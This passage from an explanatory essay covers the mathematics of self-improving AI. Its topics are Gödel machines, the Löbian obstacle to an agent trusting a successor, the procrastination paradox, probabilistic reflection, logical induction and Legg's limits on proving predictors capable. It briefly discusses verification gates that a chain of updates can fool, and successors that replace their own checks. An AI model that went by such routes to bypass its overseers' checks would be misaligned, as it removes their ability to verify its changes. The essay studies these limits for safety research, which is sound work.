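It also compares a rewrite only with those the machine's own searcher would find. A worse searcher makes waiting less valuable, so a mediocre rewrite can be optimal because the machine is unlikely to find a better one. An outside observer might see a far better design that the searcher would take a trillion years to reach.

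Even consistent axioms can lead a machine to make a bad switch if they are false. Suppose a robot's axioms include the statement that its battery lasts ten hours, when it really lasts four. This might not contradict any other axiom, but it could let the robot prove that a six-hour trip is worthwhile. Switching to a plan that included the trip would be optimal if the axioms were true, but in reality the battery would run out after four hours and leave the robot stranded.

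Even a true proof that a change raises an agent's utility may not show that the agent has become more capable. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) distinguishes such a proof from a proof that the agent can now decide a task that was beyond the resources available to it. Schmidhuber gives the example of a world in which the highest reward comes from repeating one simple action forever, as fast as possible. In that world, a Gödel machine may delete most of its own software, including the proof searcher, and be provably better off.

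Still, the Gödel machine can do some things that Hutter's designs cannot. Schmidhuber imagines one that starts with AIXI*tl* as its solver, in a world where pressing a lever always brings a reward. AIXI*tl* would first spend an enormous amount of time checking proofs. With suitable axioms, the Gödel machine could find a short proof that it should interrupt this and start pressing the lever. The Gödel machine also needs to prove only what matters for its goal, whereas Hutter's first algorithm requires programs that are correct for every possible input, even when the user cares about just one.

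### A useful rewrite that the machine cannot prove

Some good rewrites have no proof. Suppose a machine gains a point for every puzzle it solves correctly and loses one for every wrong answer, and its utility is the average number of points it gains per hour over an unlimited lifetime. Its current solver is always right and takes two hours per puzzle. A new solver takes one hour, but it also searches through all the proofs from the machine's own axioms. If it ever finds a proof that 0 = 1, it will give only wrong answers from then on.

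If the axioms are consistent, no such proof exists, so the new solver is always right and doubles the machine's income from half a point an hour to one. But if the axioms are inconsistent, the search will eventually find the contradiction, and the machine will lose a point an hour. So proving that the switch is worthwhile would amount to proving that the axioms are consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so the machine will keep its slow solver for ever.

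The machine's designers could add an axiom stating that the old axioms are consistent. This would make the switch provable, but repeating the construction with a search for contradictions in the enlarged set would produce another unprovable rewrite. A machine with a limited life has an easier task because it only needs to rule out a contradiction that turns up in time to matter. It could check the relevant proofs one by one, but that might use up the time the new solver was meant to save.

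The puzzle solver is contrived, but Hutter's fastest algorithm is a more natural case. The computer scientist Peter van Emde Boas pointed out to Hutter that the formal system in which the algorithm searches for proofs cannot prove the algorithm correct. The algorithm runs any program that has the required proof. If the system were inconsistent, it would contain such proofs for wrong programs too, so a proof that the algorithm always gives the right answer would show that the system is consistent. A Gödel machine with the same axioms therefore could not prove that replacing a slow solver with Hutter's algorithm would leave all its answers unchanged. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes a related difficulty that arises when a machine has to trust a successor that reasons by proof.

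*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem is not limited to one kind of proof. The paper studies gates, which are programs that must always finish and either accept or reject a proposed successor. Suppose the current program prints 0, and a successor is better if it prints 1. A candidate can run the gate on itself, then print 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. If the gate accepts this candidate, it has accepted a program that is no better. If it rejects the candidate, it has missed an improvement. So no gate can accept all improvements and nothing else.

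A gate that accepts only proved improvements, as the Gödel machine does, can err only by rejecting real improvements, provided that its proof system is sound. Moser and colleagues show that it must miss infinitely many of them. To confirm that a successor is better, the gate may have to prove that the current program will never print 1. Running the program may not settle this, because a program can run for ever without printing anything. In any given formal system, some true statements of this kind have no proof.

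The problem disappears if the score counts only what a program does within a fixed time and there are only finitely many candidates, because the gate can then run them all. The troublesome candidate cannot finish in time, because it would first have to run the gate, which takes longer than the limit. Schmidhuber had given a similar answer to a general theorem about undecidable properties of programs, saying that such theorems concern infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a real machine deals with a limited number of events in its lifetime. This is a good answer to the claim that self-improvement by proof is impossible, but it doesn't help a machine find the proofs that do exist.

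### The difficulty of building one

Schmidhuber later helped set out some of the clearest practical objections. He, Thórisson and others developed a different kind of self-improving system. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) explains why they built it instead of a Gödel machine, which nobody had built by then.

They first object that the theory doesn't explain where the starting parts come from. Someone has to supply a solver and a utility function general enough for a complicated world. Schmidhuber's paper allows any initial solver, however poor, because the machine will replace it once it can prove that another is better. He also argues that designers can write any assumptions about the environment as axioms, because otherwise scientists could not write papers about those assumptions. That may be true of physics, but it is much less obvious for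 "what the user meant", because a utility function for such a goal has to settle cases that nobody has thought of.

The search may be a bigger obstacle. Nivel and colleagues say that it needs either very powerful axioms, which require great foresight from the programmers, or an amount of computing that is probably out of reach. Schmidhuber's searcher improves on Hutter's by looking for short programs that write proofs, since a short program can write a very long proof. But it still finds those programs by trying them. For a program of 30 instructions, each chosen from 64 possibilities, the searcher spends only about one part in 10⁵⁴ of its time on that program.

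Schmidhuber replies that the machine can speed up its searcher, and that some improvements are easy to prove. If a change makes one of the searcher's subroutines twice as fast and takes hardly any time to install, the machine may be able to prove that the change is worthwhile without calculating either utility exactly. But it must find that first proof with the original, slow searcher. Schmidhuber recognised this, and ended his paper by asking which useful theorems designers should supply as axioms so that the machine would not have to prove them. Trained models have since made many proofs much easier to find, which weakens this objection, though a target theorem is unusually hard to prove.

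The required theorem is demanding because it covers the rest of the machine's life. Nivel and colleagues point out that the proof must show that all later rewrites, taken together, remain beneficial, which they call "extremely hard indeed". Schmidhuber considers this scope one of the design's main attractions. When critics asked what would stop a second or third rewrite from ruining the machine, he answered that the first proof already accounts for their effects. Both descriptions are accurate, because the theorem's scope gives the machine its protection and also makes the theorem hard to prove.

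Small changes could make the task easier. Schmidhuber imagines a machine with an empty fridge at eight in the evening, when the shops close at half past. It has no time to work out the best route, but it may be able to prove that setting off now is at least as good as continuing to search. It can work out the details and the next day's plans later. A relaxed version of the target theorem allows the machine to switch if it proves that switching is no worse than continuing to search. But the machine must still prove that leaving now will not spoil anything later, which is easy only if the axioms describe a fairly simple world.

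Schmidhuber's most general defence is that if a rewrite has no proof, people "cannot do much either". But people normally make improvements without proof. An engineer who trusts the axioms would install the faster puzzle solver at once, and programmers often adopt methods because they perform well in trials. A Gödel machine can also use trial results, since its axioms include the rules of probability and its utility is an expected value. But its axioms must state how those results bear on its future rewards, and it must then prove that the evidence is good enough. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces that proof with a statistical certificate.

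Bas Steunebrink, a member of Schmidhuber's group, tried to build a Gödel machine and described his progress in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. He had written a system called Sleight, in which a program can inspect and change its own code as it runs. Sleight divides the work into tiny blocks and can pause between any two of them, which gave a program on an ordinary desktop computer about 50 million chances a second to examine itself. Steunebrink considered this part of the problem solved.

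Reasoning about the program's observations was harder. Theorem provers normally assume that what they reason about does not change. In a Gödel machine, this includes the prover itself, which changes with every step of reasoning and has limited time and memory. Steunebrink did not know how well existing provers would handle this. He was also not very optimistic that someone could program a Gödel machine, start it and wait for it to become intelligent. He thought people might have to raise such systems more like children, with lessons, tests and corrections.

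He was also working on an alternative, the system that Nivel and colleagues describe. It makes small changes to its own models of the world, gives new ones little influence at first, and drops those that predict badly. After watching people talk about recycling for about 20 hours, it could take either side of a simple interview with a 100-word vocabulary, and the researchers found no errors. It did this without proving anything about its changes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Schmidhuber co-wrote, calls the Gödel machine the "theoretical ceiling" of self-improvement, but the modern systems it describes improve through training and feedback.

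## Can a system prove that a smarter successor will reason soundly?

A Gödel machine installs new software only after proving that the change is worthwhile. If the new software will also act on proofs, the machine has to judge proofs that nobody has written yet. It cannot check them in advance, because a smarter successor will find plans that the machine would have missed. The Vingean principle, described in *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), is that a theory of trust between agents must allow for an agent that cannot predict what its successor will do. The agent has to rely on some general fact about the successor instead. The obvious candidate is that whatever the successor proves is true, but two theorems of logic are obstacles to proving this.

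### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

Let *T* be a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Write *T* ⊢ φ for "*T* proves φ". Gödel found a way to express "there is a proof of φ in *T*" as a statement of arithmetic, Prov<sub>*T*</sub>(φ), so *T* can prove things about its own proofs. The statement that *T* is consistent, Con(*T*), is then ¬Prov<sub>*T*</sub>(0 = 1), which means that *T* has no proof of 0 = 1. His second incompleteness theorem is:

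if *T* is consistent, then *T* ⊬ Con(*T*).

The logician Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955. In the form that *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) gives, it holds for any statement φ:

if *T* ⊢ (Prov<sub>*T*</sub>(φ) → φ), then *T* ⊢ φ.

*T* can prove "if *T* proves φ, then φ is true" only when it can also prove φ. This is surprising because it seems that any trustworthy system should be able to prove the conditional for every φ, including conjectures it cannot settle.

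Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's. Suppose *T* proves that if φ is provable, then φ. Add "φ is false" to the axioms of *T* and call the larger system *U*. *U* proves both the conditional and the denial of φ, so it proves that *T* has no proof of φ. But *T* has no proof of φ exactly when *U* is consistent. So *U* proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent. The denial of φ therefore contradicts *T*, so *T* proves φ.

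The soundness schema of *T* is the collection of statements Prov<sub>*T*</sub>(φ) → φ, one for each φ. It has to be a collection because *T* cannot express "everything *T* proves is true" in a single sentence. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can pick out exactly the true statements of arithmetic. A consistent *T* cannot prove its whole soundness schema, because the statement with 0 = 1 in place of φ amounts to Con(*T*).

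### Why an agent cannot vouch for its equal

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this to self-improvement in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A property tiles if an agent that has it will build successors that also have it.

Suppose a controller looks after a greenhouse, and its goal *G* is that the greenhouse never freezes. It takes an action *b* only if *T* ⊢ (*b* → *G*), that is, only if it can prove that doing *b* will keep the greenhouse from freezing. It now considers handing over to a faster controller that follows the same rule with the same axioms. To approve the handover, it must prove that whatever the new controller does will achieve *G*. It knows that the new controller will do *b* only if there is a proof in *T* that *b* achieves *G*. To get from there to the conclusion that *b* really does achieve *G*, it needs

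Prov<sub>*T*</sub>(*b* → *G*) → (*b* → *G*)

for every action *b* open to the new controller. By Löb's theorem, *T* proves this only for actions that it can already prove achieve *G*. So if the old controller could approve the new one in this way, it could also prove that every available action achieves *G*, including turning off the heating in January. Its proofs would then be useless as a guide to action.

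Giving the successor stronger axioms makes the problem worse, because proving them sound would include proving *T* sound. The old controller can prove in general that a successor's reasoning is sound only if the successor has weaker axioms. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle. It also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can form sentences about themselves, and proposes two weaker logics that avoid the problem.

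A chain of three successors shows what the agents lose. Let *T*<sub>0</sub> be ordinary arithmetic. Add the soundness schema of *T*<sub>0</sub> to get *T*<sub>1</sub>, add the schema of *T*<sub>1</sub> to get *T*<sub>2</sub>, and do the same again for *T*<sub>3</sub>. If the original agent uses *T*<sub>3</sub> and each agent picks the strongest successor in the series that it can vouch for, the chain looks like this:

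| Agent | Axioms | Systems in the series it can prove sound |
|---|---|---|
| Original | *T*<sub>3</sub> | *T*<sub>2</sub>, *T*<sub>1</sub>, *T*<sub>0</sub> |
| First successor | *T*<sub>2</sub> | *T*<sub>1</sub>, *T*<sub>0</sub> |
| Second successor | *T*<sub>1</sub> | *T*<sub>0</sub> |
| Third successor | *T*<sub>0</sub> | none |

The fast puzzle solver works perfectly unless it finds a contradiction in some set of axioms. If those axioms are *T*<sub>2</sub>, the original agent can prove that the solver is safe to install, but its first successor cannot. If they are *T*<sub>1</sub>, the first successor can prove this, but the second cannot. The third successor cannot prove it even for ordinary arithmetic, only for fragments of arithmetic, although it may be by far the fastest and best informed of the four.

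### Longer descents, and a countdown that never starts

The simplest remedy is to start with a stronger system. An agent that begins with *T*<sub>*n*</sub> can have *n* successors before the series reaches ordinary arithmetic. Even a system that contains every *T*<sub>*n*</sub> allows only finitely many successors, because the first must use some particular *T*<sub>*n*</sub>, which allows only *n* more.

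This loss of strength at each step may matter little in practice. Designers who accept arithmetic have little reason to reject the trillionth system in the series, and a machine that rewrote itself a million times a day would take more than 2,700 years to use up a trillion steps. It is still unsatisfactory that the machine gives up axioms for reasons unrelated to its task. Yudkowsky's post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* calls the loss undesirable but does not claim that it would soon stop a real machine.

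The mathematician Nik Weaver notes in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed two infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen strength. A countdown shows how something like this is possible.

Suppose the proofs in set theory are numbered 1, 2, 3, …. Let *C*<sub>1</sub> be the statement that arithmetic is consistent, *C*<sub>2</sub> the statement that arithmetic plus *C*<sub>1</sub> is consistent, and so on. Agent *n* accepts arithmetic and one further axiom: if proof *k* is the first to reach a contradiction, then *C*<sub>*k*−*n*</sub> is true. If proof 1,000 were the first, agent 1 would have *C*<sub>999</sub>, agent 2 would have *C*<sub>998</sub>, and each could prove the next one's axioms consistent until the numbers ran out. If set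 theory is consistent, there is no *k* to count down from, so the numbers never run out, and the consistency of set theory guarantees that the next agent's axioms are consistent. Agent *n* can reason through both cases without knowing which is true.

Here each agent proves only that the next one's axioms are consistent, which is weaker than proving them sound but is enough for the greenhouse. Suppose consistent axioms proved that the greenhouse never freezes, in a world that a program can simulate, and it froze one night. Running the simulation up to that night would prove that it froze, contradicting the first proof. But a consistent system can still prove false claims about what eventually happens. If *T* is consistent, so is *T* with the added axiom "*T* is inconsistent". This new system proves that a search for a contradiction in *T* will eventually succeed, although it never will. Consistency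 is therefore enough for safety properties, which say that something never happens, but can be too weak for liveness properties, which say that something eventually does.

### The procrastination paradox

Full trust in a successor would cover liveness too, but it can lead to inaction. Suppose an agent must press a button, on any day it likes. Each morning it can press the button or hand over to an identical successor. It acts only if it can prove that some agent will press the button, and its axioms let it accept whatever its successor proves.

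Yudkowsky's 2013 note *The Procrastination Paradox* describes an agent whose goal is to get a button pressed, either by pressing it or by leaving the task to a successor. On Monday, the agent reasons that its successor will act on Tuesday only after proving that some agent will press the button. It trusts that whatever the successor proves is true, so it concludes that handing over is as good as pressing. It can also tell that the successor will find a suitable proof, because the same argument will be available on Tuesday. It therefore hands over. Every later agent does the same, so none ever presses the button, even though each has proved that some agent will.

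By Löb's theorem, a single system that proves its own soundness is inconsistent, so the false proof is expected. Giving each agent different axioms doesn't remove the problem. If every agent in an endless chain can accept the next one's proofs about the button, and can prove that the next one will pass the task on by the same argument, the chain can still put off pressing the button forever. A good scheme must let an agent trust its successor enough to hand over work, without letting it count a promise of later work as work done.

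### The same axioms for every generation

The mathematician Benja Fallenstein found a way for all the agents to share one set of axioms, which she called parametric polymorphism. Add to arithmetic a symbol κ that stands for some natural number, without specifying which. Call the result *T*<sub>κ</sub> and give it this extra rule:

if κ > 0 and *T*<sub>κ</sub> proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true.

An agent can therefore use its successor's theorems, but only after lowering κ by one. The rule is safe whatever κ is. If κ is 0, the rule adds nothing, so *T*<sub>κ</sub> is sound. If κ is 1, the rule relies only on *T*<sub>κ</sub> being sound when κ is 0, and the same reasoning applies to each higher value in turn.

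Suppose each greenhouse controller acts only if it can prove that the greenhouse will not freeze in the next κ days, and replaces itself every night. Tomorrow's controller will therefore act only on a proof covering κ days from tomorrow. From this, today's controller lowers κ by one and concludes that the greenhouse will be safe for κ − 1 days from tomorrow. If it can also prove that the greenhouse is safe today, it has proved safety for κ days and can approve the handover. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. The next controller can repeat this argument with the same axioms, so the proof system does not weaken with each handover.

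The button no longer causes trouble if the agent must press it within κ days. Since κ might be 0, the agent can prove it will meet this requirement only by pressing the button today. But then it cannot sensibly wait, even when waiting would be better, unless its designers give it a deadline and it counts the days down. *T*<sub>κ</sub> also cannot prove that κ is greater than 0, since that would prove its own consistency. People outside the system can see that the argument works for every value of κ and conclude that the greenhouse will never freeze, but the controllers can prove only that it will be safe for κ days.

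In *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar built some of the tools for such reasoning in HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL). In HOL, one can reason about sets and functions as well as numbers. They added the assumption that a large cardinal exists, which is an infinite set too big to reach from smaller sets with the usual operations of set theory. The sets below it form a miniature mathematical universe in which the axioms of HOL hold. If HOL proves a statement φ, then φ is true in that universe, and their software produces a proof that φ means the same inside and outside it. The user can then conclude φ itself.

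The work also used an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals to extend the method to model polymorphism, a version of the scheme for verifying software that replaces itself. This requires an assumption stronger than HOL, so the system that proves HOL sound is again stronger than HOL itself. The work made the reflection step checkable by computer, but it did not produce an agent that used this step to design a better successor.

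### Probabilities in place of proofs

Löb's theorem concerns proof, and Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that it fails for probabilities. An agent might therefore trust a successor to a high degree without proving it sound. To do this, the agent needs a consistent way to hold beliefs about its own beliefs, and it is not obvious how it could. For example, the sentence "you assign this sentence a probability below 30 per cent" is true if you assign it 29 per cent and false if you assign it 30 per cent.

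In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed that an agent should know its own probabilities to any desired precision, but not exactly. Write *P*(φ) for the probability it assigns to φ. For any numbers *a* and *b*, they require that

if *a* < *P*(φ) < *b*, then *P*(*a* < *P*(φ) < *b*) = 1.

In the example, the agent assigns the sentence a probability of exactly 30 per cent. It is certain that this probability lies between 29.99 and 30.01 per cent, but gives a 30 per cent chance that it is slightly below 30. The agent gives the sentence the same chance of being true, so its beliefs are consistent. A fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that a certain kind of mapping leaves some point unchanged, shows that such an assignment exists for all sentences at once.

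*Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. The loophole is narrow. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) shows that a related system becomes contradictory if an agent that is certain of something must also be certain that it is certain. Take the sentence "the agent is not certain of this sentence". If the agent were certain of this sentence, the rule would make it certain that it was certain, and so certain that the sentence was false. The agent therefore cannot be certain of the sentence. But the sentence states exactly that, so the agent has proved the sentence and must be certain of it.

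*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a similar use of imprecision. Suppose a program queries an oracle about whether the program is more likely than not to output 1, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Any fixed answer is wrong. A reflective oracle, which Fallenstein and others had proved to exist, may answer at random when a probability is exactly one half. The program then outputs 1 half the time, so either answer is acceptable.

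Neither existence proof shows how to build a machine. Yudkowsky wrote in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* that the obstacle would remain until somebody had a computable version of the theory and had demonstrated a self-modifying agent that used it. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) proves a related limit. No formula of arithmetic can define a probability function that gives certainty to every truth of arithmetic, because the formula would then define truth, and so no program can compute such a function.

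A commenter on Yudkowsky's post showed that an agent can have consistent beliefs about its own beliefs and still make bad decisions. In the example, the agent chooses between option A, which pays 10 if a sentence *G* is false and nothing if it is true, and option B, which pays 5. *G* states that the agent gives *G* a probability below 10 per cent. The agent gives it exactly 10 per cent, so A is worth 9. But if the agent is certain that it will choose B, the rule hardly restricts what it believes would happen if it chose A. It can believe that *G* would probably be true if it chose A, which would make A worth less than 5, and so choose B. Fallenstein also showed, in the working paper *Procrastination in Probabilistic Logic* (2014), that this approach is still subject to the button problem.

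### How a logical inductor trusts its later self

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues gave a computable method, called a logical inductor, for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and revising them with further computation. Its probabilities can be treated as prices in a betting market, where a ticket on a statement φ pays 1 if φ turns out true. The inductor must set these prices so that no reasonably fast betting program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

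This condition gives the inductor a form of self-trust. Suppose it regularly priced statements at 60 per cent when it had good reason to expect that its later price would be above 90. A bettor could buy early, sell later and profit without limit. So in the long run, the inductor must give φ a probability of at least about *p*, on the supposition that its later self will give φ more than *p*. (The theorem uses a slightly blurred version of "more than *p*" to keep out paradoxical sentences.) The inductor can defer to a later self that has done far more calculation, without predicting what that self will conclude.

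A logical inductor also becomes confident in its own axioms, to an extent that Gödel's theorem permits. On day *n*, it assigns a probability to the statement that arithmetic has no contradiction with a proof of at most 2<sup>*n*</sup> symbols, and this probability approaches 1 as *n* grows. The same holds for any other length that a program can calculate from *n*. This differs from proving consistency, because each statement covers only finitely many proofs and a high probability is not a proof.

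Logical induction's guarantees hold only in the limit, and the known algorithm is far too slow to use. Demski and colleagues point out that an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, which is dangerous if it must make important decisions early. The theorem also covers only forecasts, and trusting a later self's probability for a theorem is easier than letting that self choose what to do. An attempt in 2023 to build a decision-maker on logical induction did not lead to a theorem about tiling.

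### When an agent has no reason to change itself

The 2025 theorems in *Understanding Trust* concern agents that choose actions by expected value. Such an agent may want to modify itself if it expects to make a choice it now regards as bad. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay expects to gain $45 on average. After heads, paying only loses $10, so an ordinary agent would refuse. It would therefore benefit from rewriting itself before the toss so that it would pay.

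Demski and colleagues therefore study updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance. In the simplest version, the agent chooses its responses to all possible observations in a single decision. If its rewards depend only on its outward behaviour, the agent gains nothing by rewriting itself, since it could have chosen the same behaviour without the rewrite. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes one enormous choice and never has to trust a later self.

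Their main theorem covers an agent that chooses one response at a time. The agent knows that its later self will pick the best action by its own standards, but not which action that will be. Under five assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. One assumption limits each modification to a single response. Another requires the agent to value its later choice at least as highly as if it had already worked out the best option. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and they admit that the assumption nearly violates the Vingean principle.

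Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. The earlier theorems had a separate class of self-modifying actions that always worked. In *understanding trust project update*, Demski describes a follow-up paper in which any action may have some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* replaces perfect knowledge of the later choice's value with an approximate estimate. The agent may still prefer a modification, but by no more than the error in this estimate, and the preference disappears only if learning drives the error to zero.

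These results keep an agent's way of deciding stable but do not improve it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) treats building a trustworthy successor smarter than its maker as a harder version of the tiling problem. The third premise depends on a solution to this harder version. Demski has since turned to a model closer to current AI development. According to *Abram Demski*, his profile at the research training programme MATS, one logical inductor represents human scientific progress and another represents progress by AI, and he wants to know when the first should trust the second.

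### Does anyone need the proof?

People hand work to others without proving that they reason soundly, just as they improve their tools without proof. A mathematician who accepts a colleague's theorem could not prove that the axioms of set theory are consistent without assuming something stronger. The lack of such a proof seems a poor reason to forbid a machine to build a successor, since it would also forbid a university to appoint a professor. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the Löbian obstacle rules out full certification of a successor, and relies instead on approximate trust over a limited period.

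The usual reply is that small risks compound over many generations. For a machine to have a 99 per cent chance of surviving a billion independent modifications, each must carry a risk of only about one in a hundred billion. Ordinary testing and judgement rarely give that much confidence, but a proof might, at least for the properties it covers.

This arithmetic assumes that each generation adds a new, independent risk, but doubt about the axioms is shared between generations. If a thousand generations use the same version of set theory, either all of them are safe from contradiction or none is, so a one-in-a-million doubt about its consistency stays at one in a million. The doubt that Löb's theorem prevents an agent from removing therefore need not compound unless successors keep adding axioms. Programming errors, faulty hardware and badly learned concepts do bring new risks with each generation,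 but proving that the axioms are sound would not remove them. Even new risks can stay bounded if each successor is better at checking the next. For example, a risk of 1 per cent that halves with every generation never adds up to more than 2 per cent.

Nothing guarantees that the checks will improve, however. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which every step raises the score on a time-limited test and lowers the score that matters. Each successor might, for example, do slightly better at tasks that take an hour and worse at anything longer. They had already ruled out a gate that is always right, and they also show that allowing some error does not make a gate possible. Suppose a gate used coin tosses and gave the wrong verdict at most a third of the time. A program could run the gate on every possible sequence of tosses and take the majority verdict, which would always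 be right, and they had shown that to be impossible.

An agent can also avoid Löb's theorem by keeping the final decision. The successor looks for plans and proofs, and the original agent checks each proof before anyone acts on the plan. Once the original agent has checked a proof of φ from its own axioms, it has proved φ itself and doesn't need the general principle that all provable statements are true. Weaver similarly suggests letting the second agent think but not act, or forbidding a self-modifying machine to rewrite certain parts of its code. The original agent then has to check every important action for as long as the arrangement lasts, and its checker never changes. This burden may be modest because checking a proof is much easier than finding one, but the goal needs a precise specification, since otherwise the successor has no proof to submit.

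Yudkowsky did not claim that everyone building advanced AI must first solve the Löb problem. A reply in the discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* says that working on the problem might not bring safe AI closer, and that whoever builds such an AI may solve it along the way. The reply gives as a reason for the work that the problem is precise enough for researchers to check whether their proofs succeed, which is harder to do with verbal arguments about stable self-modification.

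## How capable can a program be and still be proved capable?

The Löbian obstacle concerns an agent that has to trust a successor's proofs. A designer who wants to prove that a program learns well faces a separate limit, which depends on how much the program can learn. Shane Legg's *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) showed that powerful prediction algorithms exist but must be very complex, and that beyond a moderate level of complexity, Gödel's incompleteness limits how far they can be analyzed.

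Legg started from Solomonoff induction, the prediction method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964 and that AIXI uses. It rules out programs that disagree with the data and predicts from the rest, giving shorter programs more weight. After 01010101, for example, the short program "repeat 01 forever" outweighs longer ones that print the same eight symbols and then something else. If any program is producing the data, the predictions soon become accurate. Like AIXI, the method can't be computed, so Legg asked whether a computable method could be nearly as general and still be simple.

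### The sequence of wrong guesses

In Legg's setting, a sequence is an endless string of zeros and ones that some program prints. A predictor is a program that reads the first symbols of a sequence and always outputs a guess at the next one. It learns the sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are right. Nobody has to know when that point comes, and the predictor may use unlimited time, memory and data. The complexity of a sequence is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. Let *P*<sub>*n*</sub> be the set of predictors that learn every sequence of complexity at most *n*.

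No predictor learns every sequence. For any predictor *p*, a program can run *p* and write down the opposite of each guess, which produces a sequence that *p* always gets wrong. This sequence can be very simple. If *p* starts by guessing 0 and then always guesses that the last symbol will repeat, the opposite sequence is 101010…. A programmer could add a rule for alternating sequences, but the improved predictor would have its own opposite sequence. Random guessing doesn't solve the problem either, because a program can estimate the predictor's odds at each step and write the symbol the predictor is less likely to guess. The predictor then does no better than a coin toss.

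The program that prints the opposite sequence consists of *p* and a few extra instructions. The sequence's complexity is therefore at most *K*(*p*) + *c*, where *K*(*p*) is the length of the shortest program equivalent to *p*, and *c* is the same for every predictor. If *p* belongs to *P*<sub>*n*</sub>, its opposite sequence must have a complexity above *n*, because otherwise *p* would learn it. It follows that

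*K*(*p*) > *n* − *c*.

If *c* is 100 bits, a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to 10,000 bits must be more than 9,900 bits long, however much time and data it has.

Predictors of about this length exist. One such predictor stores *h*, the number of programs of at most *n* bits that print forever. To guess the next symbol after *k* symbols, it runs all programs of at most *n* bits side by side until *h* of them have each printed *k* + 1 symbols. It then picks one whose first *k* symbols match the data and guesses that program's next symbol. Once *k* is large enough, only the *h* endless programs get that far, and any that still match the data are printing the right sequence. Storing *h* takes about *n* + 1 bits, plus 2 log₂(*n* + 1) bits to mark where the number ends. For *n* = 1,000, that is about 1,021 bits, on top of a fixed set of instructions.

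Finding *h* is difficult because no procedure can calculate it for every *n*. If a designer sets it too high, the resulting program will eventually wait forever, while setting it too low may leave out the program that is producing the data. Legg's proof therefore shows that a suitable predictor exists without giving a way to write it down.

### Where proof runs out

Legg's second theorem adapts Gregory Chaitin's incompleteness theorem. Chaitin proved that for any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, there is a number *L* such that the system cannot prove that any particular string has complexity above *L*, even though all but finitely many strings do.

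To see why, imagine a program that goes through all proofs until it finds one that some string has complexity above *L*, then prints that string. The program needs only the axioms, a proof checker and the number *L*. If the axioms and the checker take up 900 bits and *L* is 2,000, the whole program is shorter than 1,000 bits. If its search succeeded, it would print a string that supposedly no program of 2,000 bits or fewer can print. The search must therefore fail, so no such proof exists.

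In Legg's version, the program searches for a proof that some predictor belongs to *P*<sub>*n*</sub>, and prints the predictor. With *n* = 2,000 and the same figures, a search program of under 1,000 bits would print a predictor whose complexity must be above 1,900, which is a contradiction. So the formal system cannot prove that any particular program belongs to *P*<sub>2,000</sub>, although infinitely many do. The same holds for every larger *n*.

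Legg states the theorem for any consistent system, but his proof assumes that whatever the system proves is true. Consistency is enough if the system can also prove his first theorem. If such a system proved that a predictor was capable beyond the theorem's limit, it could also prove that the predictor is complex and, by following the search program step by step, that a short program prints it. The system would then be inconsistent.

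The exact threshold depends on the formal system and the programming language. For reasonable choices, Legg puts it "in the order of 1000" bits, the length of a very short program. Stronger axioms can raise the threshold, but only by including the missing information. If designers added the true value of *h* as an axiom, the system could prove that the predictor built on *h* belongs to *P*<sub>*n*</sub>. That axiom would contain about *n* bits of information and could not be proved from the original axioms.

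Legg concludes in one version of his paper's abstract that beyond moderate complexity, the development of powerful AI algorithms "can only be an experimental science". In the body of the paper, he writes that developing very general prediction algorithms must at some point become "mainly an experimental endeavour", because the theory becomes so difficult to work with. The theorem supports this milder claim better, because it rules out proofs of one very demanding guarantee, and designers may still be able to prove others. Legg also applies his results to agents that seek rewards, since they have to predict which actions will bring rewards.

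### What a short program can provably learn

Belonging to *P*<sub>*n*</sub> is hard because a predictor must learn every sequence up to a given complexity. A simple predictor can still learn some sequences far more complex than itself. One that looks for repetition will learn any block of random bits repeated forever, even if the block is a million bits long, because all the complexity comes from the data. A sequence is hard in Legg's sense only if predicting it requires information that no amount of observation reveals.

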